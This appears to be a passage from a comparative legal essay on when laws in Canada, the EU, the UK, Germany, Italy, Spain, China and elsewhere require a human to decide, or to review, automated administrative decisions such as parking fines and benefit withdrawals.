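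The Federal Court of Canada did intervene in *Barre v. Canada* (2022), where software may have supplied some of the evidence. A decision-maker had withdrawn refugee status from two people after the government compared their photographs with those of Kenyan students. They objected that the government had probably used facial recognition, which is unreliable for women of colour. The court quashed the decision, mainly because the decision-maker had not adequately explained why they refused to look into this objection. A human had made the final decision, as Level III would require, but had not properly examined where the evidence came from.

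### Criticism and replies

One of Daly's objections is that the directive requires a human decision only for high-impact systems. Some decisions call for moral or professional judgement even if a department rates their impact as low. His example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automation to claim supposed welfare debts. He suggests that the scheme might not have counted as high-impact in Canada, because the authorities could reverse a mistaken demand.

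Daly is right that "reversible" can be a misleading label, since a refund does not restore a lost tenancy. His example is less convincing as a prediction of the score, because reversibility is only one of many questions in the questionnaire, and a debt system would also earn points for its effects on income and its use of personal data. Still, Daly says only that the scheme might have fallen below the line, and a department that expected most of its debt claims to be correct could easily have rated their impact as moderate.

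Daly draws on Teresa Scassa's *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021) for this and several other points, including one about legal authority. If a statute gives a power to an official, the official may not be allowed to pass it on to a machine, even if the system has a low impact score. Canada's immigration statute expressly provides for automation, but other statutes may not. The Secretariat handles this by requiring departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, and it lists legal authority among the points the lawyers can help to confirm.

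Another of these criticisms concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The directive requires a human at the upper levels but, according to Daly, does not address the risk that this person will simply agree with the software. Bitar and colleagues, who are government staff, also warn that automation bias can interfere with the protection that human decision-makers are supposed to provide in high-impact cases. The directive does require training for officials, and the 2024 draft would also make departments record when people override the software and use those records to correct faults. The records would show how often officials disagree with a system, but somebody would have to check a sample of cases independently to find out whether the officials were right.

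The government's revisions to the directive have weakened some criticisms of it. Daly objected that it applied only to services for people outside government. The current scope guide includes federal employees, so a public servant screened out of a job competition by software now has the same safeguards as a benefit claimant. The questionnaire has also grown, from 48 risk questions in Daly's account to 65 in May 2026. More questions may catch more risks, but the department still has a stake in the answers.

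Bitar and colleagues describe directives as mandatory for departments, and the possible consequences of a breach range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals. Daly calls the directive non-binding and says that it provides no sanctions, which is too strong on paper. But Bitar and colleagues also report that the Secretariat had not taken any disciplinary action under this directive. The 2024 proposals would require a senior official to approve a summary of how each system meets the directive's requirements and send it to the Secretariat before the system goes into use. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview.

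The person affected by a decision needs a way to correct it more than she needs an official to be penalised. Karanicolas wanted a specific procedure for complaints from people and communities, including complaints about biased results. The 2024 draft partly met this by requiring departments to document complaints and to make recourse timely, effective and easy to access. But it gave nobody a right to contest the impact level. If the department has wrongly put the disability system at Level II, the recipient can appeal against losing her benefit, but the directive gives her no way to demand that an official decide the next case.

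## Laws that set a threshold of significance

Unlike Canada's directive, which sets duties for departments, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to individuals. Under Article 22, a person has a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that produces legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right therefore applies only to decisions whose effects meet this threshold.

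An organisation may make a fully automated decision above the threshold only if it needs the decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, Article 22 leaves that law to set the safeguards.

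Public authorities mostly depend on a law that authorises automated decisions. A city has no contract with the driver it fines, and the GDPR's preamble says that consent is unlikely to be freely given when a public authority has much more power than the person it asks. In the public sector, the main effect of Article 22 is therefore that legislators must authorise automation and attach safeguards before an authority can use it.

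Governments long disagreed about whether the person has to invoke this right. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) reports that under the EU's 1995 directive, Belgium prohibited such automated decisions while Sweden let people opt out of them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. A right that people had to invoke would not help a driver who pays a mistaken fine without objecting.

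### From judging character to measuring effects

The duty to involve a human in automated decisions began in France and originally had no threshold of significance. The data protection law of 1978 restricted automated decisions that assessed people's behaviour by profiling their personality. Courts could not rely on such profiles at all, and authorities and companies could not use them as the only basis for a decision. The legislators were worried about machines judging people's character, even when the consequences were small.

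The 1995 directive added the requirement of a legal or significant effect but still covered only processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person. Two cases that Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe show that this second condition was a poor guide to what was at stake, since it protected people from personalised car-hire prices but not from statistical evidence in a criminal case. In 1998 France's Court of Cassation held that the rule did not cover statistics comparing physiotherapists' treatments and fees with those of their colleagues, because the statistics did not define anyone's personality. Italy's regulator, applying the Italian version of the rule, fined a car-sharing company 60,000 euros for setting personalised rates from customers' habits, and the Italian Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2021.

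The GDPR no longer requires a decision to involve an evaluation of the person for Article 22 to apply. Software that matches a number plate to a registered keeper doesn't assess anyone's character, so the older rules would not have covered it. It can fall under Article 22 because of how the resulting fine affects the driver.

### What counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who could not get a loan asked the agency about the data behind her score. It gave her the score and a general description of the method but kept the weightings secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. On that view, nobody would have had to explain her score to her, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

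The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with poor scores. A narrower reading would have let organisations avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another make the final decision.

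The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition. It interpreted the exception for decisions authorised by law in light of the preamble, so such a law must provide at least for human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the outcome. This fills the gap the article leaves for public authorities. A law that lets a city automate 80-euro fines must therefore give drivers human review on request, which is the same minimum that the argument from dignity supported.

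The *SCHUFA* judgment concerned a private company, but public bodies also use programs to produce estimates that staff then use in making decisions. In 2020 Austria's data protection authority stopped the public employment service from using a program that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. A court lifted the ban because advisers made the final decisions. Later in the same month as the *SCHUFA* judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling, holding that the lower court had to examine how far the advisers' decisions actually depended on the estimates.

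It is hard to say how much dependence on the software is too much. On the earlier figures for disability withdrawals, a careful official who made no wrong reversals would disagree with the software in 10 cases out of 1,000, while one who approved everything without reading it would never disagree. Both agree with the software at least 99 per cent of the time, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that officials aren't thinking about the cases. A court would have to find out what the officials read, how long they had and what they did when the software was wrong.

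### The three cases under Article 22

The GDPR has a threshold of significance, but it barely distinguishes the fine from the loss of the disability benefit. Both have legal effects, because the fine creates a debt and the withdrawal ends an entitlement. The Data Protection Board gives the denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The article sets no minimum amount. Some lawyers infer from the word "similarly" that a legal effect must also be significant, which might exclude a very small fine, but the wording does not require that reading.

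Article 22 of the GDPR less clearly covers the granted housing allowance, because the applicant got what she asked for. The EU directive on police and criminal justice data restricts fully automated decisions that have an *adverse* legal effect. The GDPR omits that word, which suggests that it covers favourable decisions too. Germany's data protection act also has an exception for insurers that grant a claim in full, which would be unnecessary if Article 22 did not apply to grants.

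That directive may also govern the parking fine, if national law treats parking violations as offences. The result for the driver is much the same, because software may impose the fine only if a law authorises it and gives her at least a right to human intervention.

Article 22 further restricts the disability decision if the software uses medical information. It allows fully automated decisions based on health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires suitable safeguards in either case. The recipient then has stronger protection than the driver because the decision uses health data. The restriction would probably not apply if the agency withdrew the same 9,000 euros a year solely because of her earnings.

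Stakes matter more when a measure has no legal effect. Suppose a fraud program flags a claimant and automatically sends her a request for payslips. If she only has to spend an hour finding them, the effect is probably too small. If the agency also delays her payment for a month, the effect may be significant, particularly if she has no savings. Under the Data Protection Board's guidelines, the test is whether a decision could greatly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The guidelines add that a decision with little effect on most people can significantly affect a vulnerable person. A person's means therefore matter under Article 22 in these borderline cases, but not in ordinary public decisions, which meet the threshold because they have legal effect.

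### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The article would list the conditions under which organisations may make certain decisions, instead of being worded as a right not to be subject to them. The three grounds would remain, but a company could rely on a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

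At present an organisation has to show that it needs full automation for the contract, which is difficult if its staff could do the job by less intrusive means. Businesses that support the change regard it as a clarification. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil liberties groups, objects that a company could justify automation simply by designing its service to depend on it. Her objection is strong if "necessary" is to have any independent meaning. The customer could still ask for human intervention and contest the decision, but only after the software had made it.

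The amendment would make little difference to decisions about fines and benefits, because authorities rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which the Commission did not propose to loosen. It could matter when a public body acts through contracts. For example, a city-owned housing company that uses software to choose its tenants could more easily argue that the tenancy contract justifies making the decision without a human.

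The member states opposed the Commission's proposal on fully automated decisions early on. The first draft of their position, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, would have deleted it, according to the German news site Netzpolitik's article *Datenschutz-Reform*. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22, which EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls one of the GDPR's key safeguards.

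The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's summary of the planned GDPR amendments, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists none to Article 22, so the deletion has probably survived. Either way, the existing article remains in force. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February, after which it can begin negotiations with the Council. In March 2026 the European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, called for agreement on simplification measures before the end of the year, according to a Council of the EU document. This part of the package will almost certainly miss that deadline.

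Parliament could still revive the proposal. According to the privacy group noyb, cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most members of the centre-right European People's Party tend to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members want to keep the present ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. These positions concern the whole package, so they may not reflect members' views on automated decisions. The governments' votes are also a poor guide to such views. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and mentions that Germany wanted an impact assessment and had objections on cookies. The Paypers, however, counts Germany among the supporters.

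### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices and imposes most of its duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Once a system meets the high-risk threshold, the oversight must be proportionate to its risks, degree of autonomy and context of use, but the Act does not assign scores or levels of the kind used in Canada.

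The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A public body that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not generally require them to consider each case. A benefits agency might comply by having trained staff monitor the software, check doubtful cases and stop it when something goes wrong, if this was enough for the risk.

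Article 14 does require people to consider each case when a system identifies someone at a distance, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each independently catches half of the false matches, together they catch three quarters. The second person adds much less if she tends to approve whatever her colleague has. The Act's preamble allows the authority to rely on automatic logs of the two checks, which can record that both people approved the match but not how carefully they looked.

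This rule has a broad exception. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Even with a waiver, other provisions forbid the police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of such a system.

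Annex III lists most of the uses that count as high-risk. It includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The preamble mentions social security, protection in cases of illness and dependency, and housing assistance, so both benefits in the running examples are of a kind the list covers. The list does not include parking fines.

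The Act does not apply to software that only executes rules written by people, even if its use is on the list. The housing allowance program therefore falls outside the Act, as does a program that withdraws the disability benefit by comparing earnings with a fixed limit. A listed AI system is also not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The provider judges whether this exemption applies, but cannot use it for a system that profiles people, as many programs that assess claimants would.

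The Act does not generally prohibit fully automated decisions, although De Bellis, discussing an automated tax penalty, reports a reading under which they are unlawful. The Act bans specific practices, including predicting solely from profiling that someone will commit a crime, and it restricts decisions based on biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, it requires effective oversight but not a human decision in every case. The general restriction on fully automated decisions comes from the GDPR, which continues to apply alongside the Act.

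Annex III's exception for systems that detect financial fraud belongs to the entry on credit scoring, so it does not support the other reading, that all such systems are excluded from the high-risk category. The exception means that a bank's fraud detection does not become high-risk merely because that entry covers assessments of creditworthiness. It does not affect the separate entry for public benefits. The tax program may still fall outside the high-risk category, because Annex III has no entry for tax assessment and, under the preamble, systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems.

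A program that flags benefit fraud is harder to classify. If an authority uses AI to decide whose benefit to revoke or reclaim, the entry clearly covers the program. If the program only suggests whom to investigate, the authority could argue that its purpose is to select cases for inspection. But an alert that regularly leads officials to stop payments should count as part of revoking benefits, for much the same reason that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision.

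None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the Council adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026 that set new fixed dates. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists the dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. A benefits agency may have longer for older software, since the 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply.

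### Thresholds in Britain, the United States and Norway

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's threshold when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rules for decisions that meet it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect. Organisations may generally automate such decisions fully if they inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. A minister can specify by regulation which effects count as significant.

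The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to the running cases, assuming that the disability decision uses medical data and the other two programs work as described at the start.

| Law | Housing allowance granted | 80-euro parking fine | Disability benefit withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software may decide if a law authorises it | Software may decide if a law authorises it | Software may decide under a law that serves a substantial public interest, or with explicit consent |
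| AI Act, Article 14 | Outside the Act | Not high-risk | Effective oversight if the software is AI |
| UK Act of 2025 | Software may decide, with safeguards | Software may decide, with safeguards | Stricter conditions for full automation |

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, or access to housing and critical government services. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The disability software would qualify if a federal agency used AI to withdraw the benefit. Because the test concerns how much the decision depends on the output, an agency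 cannot avoid these requirements just by having an official sign off on the decision. It can still argue that the output was only one consideration among several and not a principal basis.

Norway applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, so its authorities also need a law before they can fully automate decisions with legal effects. In 2019, the law commission that prepared its new Public Administration Act proposed that the government authorise automation by regulation, field by field. Authorities would not need such a regulation for decisions that are minimally intrusive for the individual. This comes closer to a threshold based on stakes than Article 22 does, because it separates minor from serious decisions even when both have legal effects. But whoever applies it must still decide whether an 80-euro fine is minimally intrusive for someone who loses a tenth of their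 monthly income to it.

### Disputes about significance

A single threshold is easier to apply than Canada's questionnaire, at least when it is clear which side a decision falls on. An agency knows before it buys software whether it will need officials to decide, and a recipient can check whether the agency has complied. The phrase "legal effects" is mostly clear in this way for public decisions, since hardly anyone would dispute that a fine has a legal effect. The drawback is that it puts the fine and the disability benefit on the same side of the threshold.

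The phrase "similarly significant" can separate small harms from large ones, but people disagree about where to draw the line. When Uber drivers in the Netherlands challenged the software that allocates rides, the Amsterdam District Court held in 2021 that the allocation did not affect them significantly enough. The Court of Appeal disagreed about the same system in 2023, so the drivers waited two years to learn that they had the right.

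A threshold in euros would prevent many disputes over which decisions are significant, but it would be easier to evade. If officials had to decide every repayment demand above 1,000 euros, an agency that wanted 1,800 euros back could send two automated demands for 900 euros each. The law could apply the threshold to the total demanded from a person within a year, but the agency would then need reliable records across all its programs.

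### Token involvement

Article 22 has a second condition, that a decision be "solely" automated, and an authority can choose whether its decisions meet that condition. If a person takes part in a meaningful way, the article's restrictions no longer apply. An agency that lacks a law authorising automation might therefore try to avoid the restrictions by having an official approve each withdrawal without opening the file.

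At the wage assumed earlier, a half-minute signature costs about 33 cents and a review costs ten euros. For 10,000 decisions to withdraw disability benefits, the agency would pay about 3,300 euros for signatures or 100,000 euros for reviews. If signatures were enough to avoid Article 22, the agency could save nearly 97 per cent of the cost of reviews and still tell recipients that a human had decided.

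For the law to count a person as involved in a decision, they must do more than sign it. The Data Protection Board requires the person to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and to consider factors besides the software's recommendation. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that courts and regulators increasingly examine the whole organisation, including its reporting lines and staff training. In the Uber litigation, the Court of Appeal considered the human part in blocking several drivers' accounts little more than symbolic. The British act likewise treats a decision as solely automated unless a human is meaningfully involved.

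Enforcement has been uneven. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna reviewed more than 70 rulings, regulatory decisions and guidance documents from before May 2022, and found that courts had often accepted limited human involvement as enough to take a decision outside Article 22. *SCHUFA* makes it harder to avoid Article 22 in this way when one body calculates a score and another relies on it. It is less clear what the judgment adds when the same agency runs the software and employs the official, because courts could already ask whether the official's involvement was meaningful, which is much the same question.

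People still have some protection when Article 22 does not apply. Authorities in France and Sweden stopped schools from using facial recognition to control entry or record attendance because the schools had no lawful basis for processing the data and the systems were disproportionate. The authorities did not have to decide whether Article 22 covered the systems. General requirements of lawfulness and proportionality can stop an unlawful system, but they do not by themselves entitle the disability recipient to have someone reconsider a withdrawal that an official has already signed.

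A legislator could remove much of an agency's incentive to add a token signature by letting recipients demand a proper human review whether or not an official took part in the original decision. This would not help people who do not object, so the agency should also have to show that its officials catch mistakes. It could mix 20 deliberately wrong withdrawals into a batch of 1,000 files, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect, and count how many the officials correct, since officials who only sign would correct none.

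## Laws that draw the line by discretion, by adverse outcome, or not at all

A legislator can avoid disputes about which decisions are significant by choosing a criterion unrelated to the size of the loss. The main test in German law is whether the authority has a choice to make. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic devices if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

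Discretion lets an authority choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, whereas a margin of appreciation lets it judge whether they are met, as when examiners mark an oral examination. Courts review that judgement only in part. According to Ludwigs and Velling, section 35a was introduced on 1 January 2017 by a statute that modernised tax procedure.

### Germany's line and the stakes

Section 35a lets software make a decision, whatever the amount at stake, only if fixed criteria determine the outcome and another law permits automation. Under those conditions, software may cancel a payment that someone lives on. But if a café owner asks to put two tables on the pavement for a fee of 50 euros, an official must decide, because the city has to weigh her trade against the space pedestrians need.

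So far, German authorities have hardly used section 35a. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, give two practical examples, which are vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee of a little over 18 euros a month. The rule on broadcasting notices, in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the condition about discretion. These are low-stakes decisions, but section 35a would not stop the legislature from adding high-stakes ones.

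Section 35a would not govern the disability benefit, because German tax and social law have their own procedural codes. According to *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger, 2024), both codes allow full automation unless the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it, and the authority chooses whether to automate. A benefits agency may therefore let software withdraw 9,000 euros a year if the criteria are fixed and nothing about the case calls for an official. The agency could treat the size of the loss as a reason to involve an official, but the wording of the codes does not require it to.

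When Germany introduced full automation, it also required authorities to consider relevant facts that people report and the software would miss. The tax code lets a taxpayer write in a special section of the return that her case needs a person, and an official then deals with it. Officials also handle returns that they select at random or that a risk program flags by confidential criteria. The other two codes contain the duty but do not say how someone can get an official to look at her information.

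Older provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act weaken this protection. They let an authority that uses automatic devices skip the hearing before a decision and sometimes omit the reasons for the decision. Without a hearing, someone who doesn't know what the authority is planning can't supply a fact that its software lacks. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think the legislature should revise the exception for hearings, and they cite a commentary that calls the exception for reasons dead law.

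An authority that ignores section 35a risks little. A fully automated decision without the necessary legal basis is unlawful but usually not void, so it binds anyone who fails to challenge it in time. A court may also disregard the breach as an error of form. If the decision required discretion, the flaw is more serious and the decision may be void.

In 2021 the Spanish region of Aragon also banned the full automation of decisions that involve discretion. Spain's national law has no such limit, but it requires an authority to name the bodies that specify, program, maintain and supervise an automated system, and the body responsible when someone appeals. Tahirí Moreno (2023) reports in *El principio de presunción de falibilidad de las decisiones algorítmicas desfavorables* that Spanish scholars disagree about such a limit. Ponce Solé would reserve discretionary decisions for humans, while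 Cerrillo Martínez would let software make them if they involve little discretion or depend on technical rather than political criteria.

### Choosing in advance

The main reason to draw the line at discretion is that a program fixes in advance a choice the law meant someone to make case by case. Ferrari Zumbini observes that authorities increasingly exercise their discretion when they design an algorithm, which raises questions about legitimacy and democratic control. Suppose the city's software refuses café tables wherever the pavement is narrower than two metres. Whoever chose that figure has already refused a café on a 1.95-metre pavement in a street where hardly anyone walks. The city has discretion so that an official can make an exception in such a case.

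But the city could get the same result without software by telling its officials to refuse tables on any pavement under two metres. Authorities often issue such guidelines so that similar cases get similar answers. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call automation under these guidelines a borderline case. They add that it may be lawful where the authority formally has discretion but only one outcome is acceptable in practice.

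A strict ban also excludes useful applications. If the guidelines allow tables on every pavement wider than three metres, software could grant requests for those pavements in seconds and leave the rest to officials. If 700 of 1,000 requests were for wide pavements and each review cost ten euros, the city would save 7,000 euros and 700 applicants would not have to wait. The neighbours might still want someone to consider the noise, so the city would need a way for them to object.

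The discretion rule can also permit too much automation. A statute may require an authority to refuse something if there is a "prevailing public interest" against it. Courts can fully review whether such an interest exists, so lawyers class the decision as rule-bound, and section 35a would allow software to make it. Some German scholars want to exclude these decisions, arguing that algorithms cannot handle such vague terms, but the legislative history does not support their reading. Their technical argument is also weaker now that language models can write a plausible assessment of the public interest, though this does not settle whether an authority should rely on one.

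The rule has little effect on software that only makes recommendations. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no strong barriers to such systems in German law, and warn that officials may accept the recommendations instead of exercising their discretion. The café owner is still entitled to an official's decision, but the official may accept the program's recommendation after half a minute.

Bavaria dropped the condition about discretion in 2022. Its digital law requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. Authorities that fully automate a procedure must also offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, with easy-to-find contact details. The café owner can therefore talk to someone, but the law does not guarantee that a person will make the decision.

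### Italy's rule for AI

Italy's Law 132/2025 confines AI in public administration to a supporting role, whether a decision is large or small, favourable or unfavourable. Only a person may decide, and that person alone is responsible for the decision. The law also directs authorities to use AI to become more efficient, shorten procedures and provide more and better services. These aims are easy to combine when an official uses AI to summarise a long medical file, but they conflict when a city has to issue a million parking fines and a person must decide each one.

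The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, had earlier been more favourable to automation. Its rulings concerned an algorithm that assigned teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers complained that it had sent them far from home although they had asked for nearer posts, while lower-ranked colleagues had done better. In ruling 2270/2019, the court said that authorities should be encouraged to automate serial or standardised procedures that involve many applications, reliable data and no discretion. But it ruled for the teachers because nobody could explain how the algorithm had reached its results.

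In ruling 8472/2019, the Council of State saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to rule-bound decisions. It set three conditions, which it repeated in ruling 881/2020. First, people must be able to find out that an algorithm was involved and understand how it works. Second, the algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision, so the process must include a person who can check, confirm or reject the result. Third, the algorithm must not discriminate.

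The court's second condition is less strict than Law 132/2025. A ministry might satisfy the condition by having an official review every posting that a teacher contests, since that official can reject the algorithm's result. The statute requires a person to hold the power to decide from the start. Neither the rulings nor the statute makes an exception for trivial decisions.

The Italian law does not say how long the official must look at each fine or what she must read. Spending a quarter of an hour on each of a million parking fines would take 250,000 hours, or the work of about 156 people at 1,600 hours a year. Spending half a minute on each would take about five people. If releasing a thousand fines with one click is enough, the rule adds nothing for the driver. A strict interpretation would require real consideration of every fine, which on the earlier figures would cost far more than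 the harm it prevents.

The law applies only to AI, so it does not cover many trivial decisions. It uses the definition in the EU's AI Act, which leaves out fixed-rule software such as the housing allowance program, or a program that withdraws the disability benefit when earnings pass a set limit. Plate recognition often relies on machine learning, so an Italian city might need an official to decide an 80-euro fine, while an agency could withdraw 9,000 euros a year without involving an official.

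The Council of State's conditions reduce this gap, because the court did not limit them to machine learning. The recipient of the disability benefit could insist that someone be able to check and reject the result, though perhaps only after she objects. Italy's rule is therefore the same whatever the stakes, but the protection still varies with the technology.

### Software grants, people refuse

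Tahirí Moreno, then a doctoral researcher in administrative law, proposed letting software make favourable decisions on its own, but not unfavourable ones. A favourable result would take effect immediately. The law would presume an unfavourable result to be wrong, so it would have no effect until an official had compared it with the application. The official could correct the mistake and grant the request, or confirm the result and give reasons based on the facts and the law. The applicant would also get a hearing.

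In Tahirí Moreno's example, software processes 1,000 subsidy applications and finds that 900 qualify. Those 900 applicants get their decisions at once, and officials examine the other 100. At ten euros a review, this costs 1,000 euros instead of 10,000. He accepts that checking every application would leave the authority no better off than before. The savings therefore depend on most results being favourable. Every parking fine is unfavourable, so the city would have to check all one million.

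He bases the proposal on the duty to give reasons and on the ban on arbitrary decisions in Spain's constitution. Unlike Ponce Solé, he does not treat empathy as a legal argument, because the law requires officials to apply it correctly but does not require them to feel anything for the applicant. This makes his case for human involvement narrower but easier to test, since a court can check whether an official gave adequate reasons.

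He limits the proposal to decisions without discretion, made by either fixed-rule software or supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. He is wrong to think that people determine a supervised model's output in advance and can easily explain it, because the labels are known only for the training examples. A large neural network that learned from labelled applications may be wrong about the next one for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. A limit based on whether the authority can explain the result would serve his purposes better than one based on the training method.

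His main evidence is BOSCO, a Spanish government program that electricity suppliers use to check whether customers qualify for a discount. Civio, a citizens' foundation, complained that the program always refused widowed people on low incomes who met the conditions. According to a 2021 judgment, the program sometimes could not calculate an applicant's entitlement because the connected databases lacked information. The authorities were then supposed to ask for documents, not treat the application as refused. But suppliers rejected people with a brief message saying their income could not be checked, and referred them to regional consumer offices that did not know how the program worked.

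Tahirí Moreno thinks his rule would probably have prevented all of these wrongful refusals. That is too optimistic, because an official who saw only the program's message would know no more than the applicant. Still, an official who had to give reasons would need to find out whether the income was too high or missing from the database. A threshold of 1,000 euros a year might not have helped these applicants, since a discount on an electricity bill can easily be worth less than that.

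### The EU's travel authorisation

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply a similar rule to visitors who do not need a visa. Software will compare each application with several databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, the system can issue the authorisation without an official. If something matches, a national unit has to examine the application manually and approve or refuse it, according to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*.

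ETIAS is not yet operating, so nobody can say how often the national units will disagree with the software. *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) reported in August that the official website was not accepting applications. Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* has since reported that the president of the European Commission announced a 2027 launch in a letter to the member states before the European Council's October meeting. The Commission has not set an exact date.

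The consequences of a wrong approval help to explain the design. An authorisation costs 20 euros and lasts up to three years, but it does not guarantee entry, because border guards still check each visitor and may catch a mistaken approval. A wrongly refused traveller never reaches the border, so the manual examination is the last chance to correct the mistake before she loses her trip.

That examination takes time. AFAR's *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement* reports that, according to the official website, most applications should be processed within minutes, but some may take four days, 14 if the authorities want more documents, or 30 if they want an interview. An applicant whom the software wrongly flags may miss her flight even if the official then approves her. The risk indicators, which a unit at the border agency Frontex defines, therefore affect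 people before any official refuses them. Under a rule based only on the final outcome, the flag would need no separate human check.

### What Chinese law says

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people reject decisions made solely by automated means if the effect on their rights and interests is major. This qualifies De Bellis's finding that China bans unfavourable decisions based on technology alone, because the right is closer to the European threshold than to such a ban, and it depends on the person objecting. Ferrari Zumbini considers these protections only theoretical so far. She reports no case in which a citizen obtained information in court about an algorithm that a public authority had used.

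China's Administrative Penalty Law comes closer to what De Bellis describes. Since 2021 it has required authorities to review the recordings of automatic monitoring equipment before using them as evidence for a penalty. A city must therefore check a camera image before using it to fine a driver, however small the fine. But the rule covers only penalties that rest on such recordings, so it would not stop software from withdrawing a disability benefit because of an earnings record.

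### When a grant hurts someone

A favourable decision can turn into a debt. Suppose an agency's software sets a tenant's housing allowance 100 euros a month too high, and the agency notices after 18 months. It demands 1,800 euros that she has already spent on rent. An official reviews the demand because it is unfavourable, and correctly finds that the agency overpaid her. A human check would have helped her far more at the start, but the rule did not require one because the original decision was in her favour.

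Tahirí Moreno's proposal leaves this risk with the recipient because it treats automated grants as provisional, even though they take effect immediately. A legislator could instead forbid the agency to reclaim money if the applicant gave correct information and had no reason to notice the mistake. The agency would then have to weigh its own losses against the cost of review. If the software overpaid 20 of 1,000 tenants by 1,800 euros each, the agency would lose 36,000 euros. Reviewing all the grants would cost 10,000 euros and, if officials caught half the errors, save 18,000.

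It can also be unclear whether a decision is favourable. If the software sets a housing allowance 30 euros a month too low, the applicant still receives an approval, and an authority that counts only refusals as unfavourable will not check it. Extending the rule to every award below the amount requested would usually not help, because applicants for a housing allowance usually report their rent and income and let the agency calculate the amount, rather than request a specific sum.

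Competitions are harder still, because a mistake in one applicant's favour can make another lose. Suppose 300 firms apply for 100 grants and software ranks them. It gives one firm too many points and puts it in 40th place, which pushes another firm down from 100th to 101st. An official who reviews the 200 refusals will find that the software scored the firm in 101st place correctly. The mistake is in a winning firm's file, which nobody has to check if the law requires review only of refusals.

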